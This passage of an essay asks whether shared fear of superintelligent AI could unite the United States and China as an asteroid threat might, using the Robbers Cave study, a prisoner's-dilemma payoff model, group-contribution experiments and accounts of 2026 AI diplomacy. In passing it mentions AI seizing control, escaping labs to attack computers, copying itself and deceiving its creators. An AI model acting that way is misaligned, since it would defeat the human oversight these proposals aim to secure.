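Hinton and Tegmark both appeal to a shared danger. Tegmark's phrase "suicide race" implies that the United States and China have nothing to win. Despite his image of an invasion fleet, Hinton doesn't expect them to become friends. In the July 2025 interview published by Digital Watch, he agreed that the West's fear of losing an AI race to China was a fundamental problem, and pointed out that China has the same fear about America. He suggested the two countries start with what he called the "thin end of a wedge", cooperating on training methods that would make an AI less likely to try to seize control.

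Rendall and his co-authors explain why an outside threat might unite rivals. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This took very little trust, because a lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer whether or not the Soviet Union kept its promises.

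Slowing down or stopping is much harder to arrange, because a country that stops gives something up and may achieve nothing if its rival carries on.

### A common enemy or a common task

In the most famous research on uniting rivals, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team brought 22 boys, most of them eleven years old, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954. They divided the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and had them compete for prizes. The groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals didn't reduce the hostility, and the boys threw food at each other.

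Sherif's team then arranged problems that both groups needed to solve. The camp's water supply failed, and a truck meant to fetch food wouldn't start, so both groups pulled it with the rope they had used for tug-of-war. After several such problems the hostility had faded, and most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus.

Sherif called these tasks superordinate goals and distinguished them from a common enemy. At a camp in 1949, he had combined two hostile groups into one team to play against outsiders. This helped for a while, but he thought uniting some groups against others would lead to larger conflicts. An asteroid would give humanity a superordinate goal, whereas an alien fleet would be a common enemy.

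In the Robbers Cave experiment, two rival groups of boys worked together to pull a stalled truck. Both groups wanted the truck to move, and everyone could see who was pulling. Superintelligent AI resembles this situation less than an asteroid strike or an alien arrival does. Each country needs its rival to refrain from building it, but can't see inside the rival's data centres, and each might gain by building it anyway.

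Later critics have also weakened Sherif's result. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry described a camp he had run in New York State the year before Robbers Cave. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them. They resisted attempts to turn them against each other and began to suspect the adults, and Sherif abandoned the study. Michael Billig had argued in 1976 that the camp staff were a third group with power over the other two. At Robbers Cave, the staff created the rivalry and then supplied the broken truck. Nobody has that kind of power over the United States and China. The Robbers Cave study shows that a shared task can reconcile rivals, but it involved 22 boys under adult control, so it is a poor guide to how often a shared task would reconcile governments.

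### Why an asteroid is the easier problem

A simple model with made-up numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose that each of two rival countries would lose 100 units in an asteroid impact, and that either could deflect the asteroid alone at a loss of 5. Each would prefer that the other act, but would much rather lose 5 than 100. A country would do better to do nothing only if it was more than 95% sure that its rival would act. The two countries therefore don't need trust or a treaty for one of them to deflect the asteroid.

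Now suppose that both countries could build superintelligence. If both stop, each gets 0. If one races, it gains 20 from being ahead and the other loses 10, but both face a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. That risk lowers each country's average result by 10, to 10 for the racer and −20 for its rival. If both race, each gains 5 but faces a 15% risk of the catastrophe, for an average result of −10.

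| | Country B stops | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A stops** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −20, B gets 10 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 10, B gets −20 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

A does better by racing whether B stops (10 rather than 0) or races (−10 rather than −20). The same is true for B, so both race and get −10, although both could have had 0 by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries know the catastrophe would hurt them equally, but the shared danger doesn't unite them because each still does better by racing.

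Unlike in the model, real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which offers some hope. A country may hold back now because it expects its rival to retaliate later. The prospect of retaliation matters only if the rival would find out in time and could still catch up. A country that expected to win permanently by getting superintelligence first would have less reason to fear it.

### What belief in the danger changes

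Warnings about AI could change the result by persuading both governments that the risk is higher. A country that races alone gains 20, so if it believes that racing alone carries more than a 20% risk of losing 100, it would do better to stop too when its rival has stopped. In the table below, both countries still get 0 if they both stop.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Racing alone | Stopping alone | Both racing | How sure a country must be that its rival will stop |
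|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 10 | −20 | −10 | No level is enough |
| 25% | 30% | −5 | −35 | −25 | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | −80 | −110 | −95 | 16% |

The last column comes from comparing the average payoffs of stopping and racing. If *q* is the chance that the rival stops, then in the middle row stopping is worth −35 × (1 − *q*) and racing is worth −5 × *q* − 25 × (1 − *q*), so stopping is better when *q* is above two-thirds. When catastrophe is certain, the threshold falls to about 16%.

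Rivals therefore need less trust when they are more afraid, but they still need some. Even in the bottom row, a country that was sure its rival would race would lose slightly less by racing too. A government that expected everyone to die might not care about 15 points, but one that was less certain of disaster could easily care about being left behind.

Experiments with money have produced a similar pattern. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Each group had to pay €120 into a common fund over ten rounds, or its members would risk losing whatever they had kept. When the risk was 90%, half the groups reached the target. At 50% only one group in ten did, and at 10% none did. The students at 10% had a good reason not to pay, since a fair share was €20 and they stood to lose at most €4 on average if they kept their money.

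In a 2012 study by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, players usually cooperated to prevent a disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. But when they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that a little less would do. Engineers can work out how hard they must push an asteroid, but nobody knows which AI model would be the first that people couldn't control, so a country can always hope that its next one will be safe.

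Warnings can also convince governments that AI is powerful without convincing them that they would lose control of it. The alien comparison has this drawback because it makes superintelligence sound enormously powerful, and some officials will want that power on their side. If being first were worth 60 instead of 20, racing alone would be worthwhile at any risk below 60%. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might even risk war to prevent it.

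Even safety research, which Hinton hopes the rivals will share, could have mixed effects. Suppose it lowers the risks from those in the middle row to those in the top row. If both countries were racing, each would improve from −25 to −10. But if they had trusted each other enough to stop, each would again do better by racing alone than by stopping too. They could both end up racing, and each would fall from 0 to −10. The research would still be worth sharing if neither country was going to stop anyway, as Hinton expects.

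An agreement with penalties could restrain rivals without changing what anyone believes about the danger. With the original numbers, a penalty of more than 10 for racing would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did. But it would be difficult to catch a country that cheated. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

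Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes almost all of the claim that it is to people and organisations associated with the United States. If they are right, China may be more willing to hold back than American officials assume. But they warn that talk of a race could push China into joining one. In the model, both countries race if each expects the other to.

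### What the talks of 2026 commit anyone to

Governments already cooperate in the way that an asteroid threat requires. In 2013 the United Nations endorsed creating the network that later issued the warning about 2024 YR4, as well as the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which advises on deflection. American, European, Russian and Chinese institutions take part. They share observations and agree in advance when to issue a warning, but no country has promised to launch a spacecraft or pay for one. That may well be enough, because a country that would lose far more in an impact than a deflection would cost has reason to pay for the mission without a treaty.

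The United States and China have made similarly loose commitments about AI, but AI needs much firmer ones. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported that month. This commits the two governments to talk but doesn't require either to limit any system. The channel could still be valuable if an AI escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise think the other country had attacked it deliberately.

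When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they went a little further, at least in words. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Without details, neither country can hold the other to these guardrails. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included it.

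On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. So far, the plan doesn't commit other countries to anything. The independent checks would matter most, because they could help each country find out whether its rivals were keeping their word. The United States and China are both members of the G20, and either could refuse to let inspectors in.

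On 13 October, scientists called for a containment body in an open letter, described in Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They asked developers to keep advanced models isolated from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They also wanted the registry of serious incidents to become public eventually. The signatories came from 34 countries, but their signatures don't bind any of those governments.

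Scientists had asked for something similar two years earlier. In September 2024 a group that included researchers from the United States, China and Britain proposed that each country set up an authority to register its AI systems. Portside reported that these authorities would agree on warning signs, such as an AI copying itself or deliberately deceiving its creators. The scientists also wanted an international body to ensure that states adopted minimum safety measures, including "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires", as quoted in Fortune (2024). It is encouraging that scientists from rival countries could agree on such a list, but governments, unlike the scientists, have to answer for falling behind.

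In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on voluntary safety measures. According to Reuters, it has no formal enforcement mechanism. In July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had told Fortune (2026) that many signatories of a letter about slowing AI wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause. This makes sense in the middle row of the table, where a company or country would be willing to stop if it could rely on the others.

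In a speech in Moscow in February 1987, ten months before he signed the missile treaty, Gorbachev (1987) argued that countries should not wait for trust before starting on disarmament and joint projects, because they come to trust each other by working together. The incident channel between the United States and China could start to build trust in this way. Each report would be a small test of the reporting country's honesty, and neither country would have to stop building anything to take part.

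A public registry could also help with the disagreement about risk. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the October letter, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. If he is right, there should be fewer escapes as laboratories improve their test environments. If escapes continued from well-built environments, governments that now think the risk is small would have a reason to raise their estimates, and would know their rivals had seen the same evidence.
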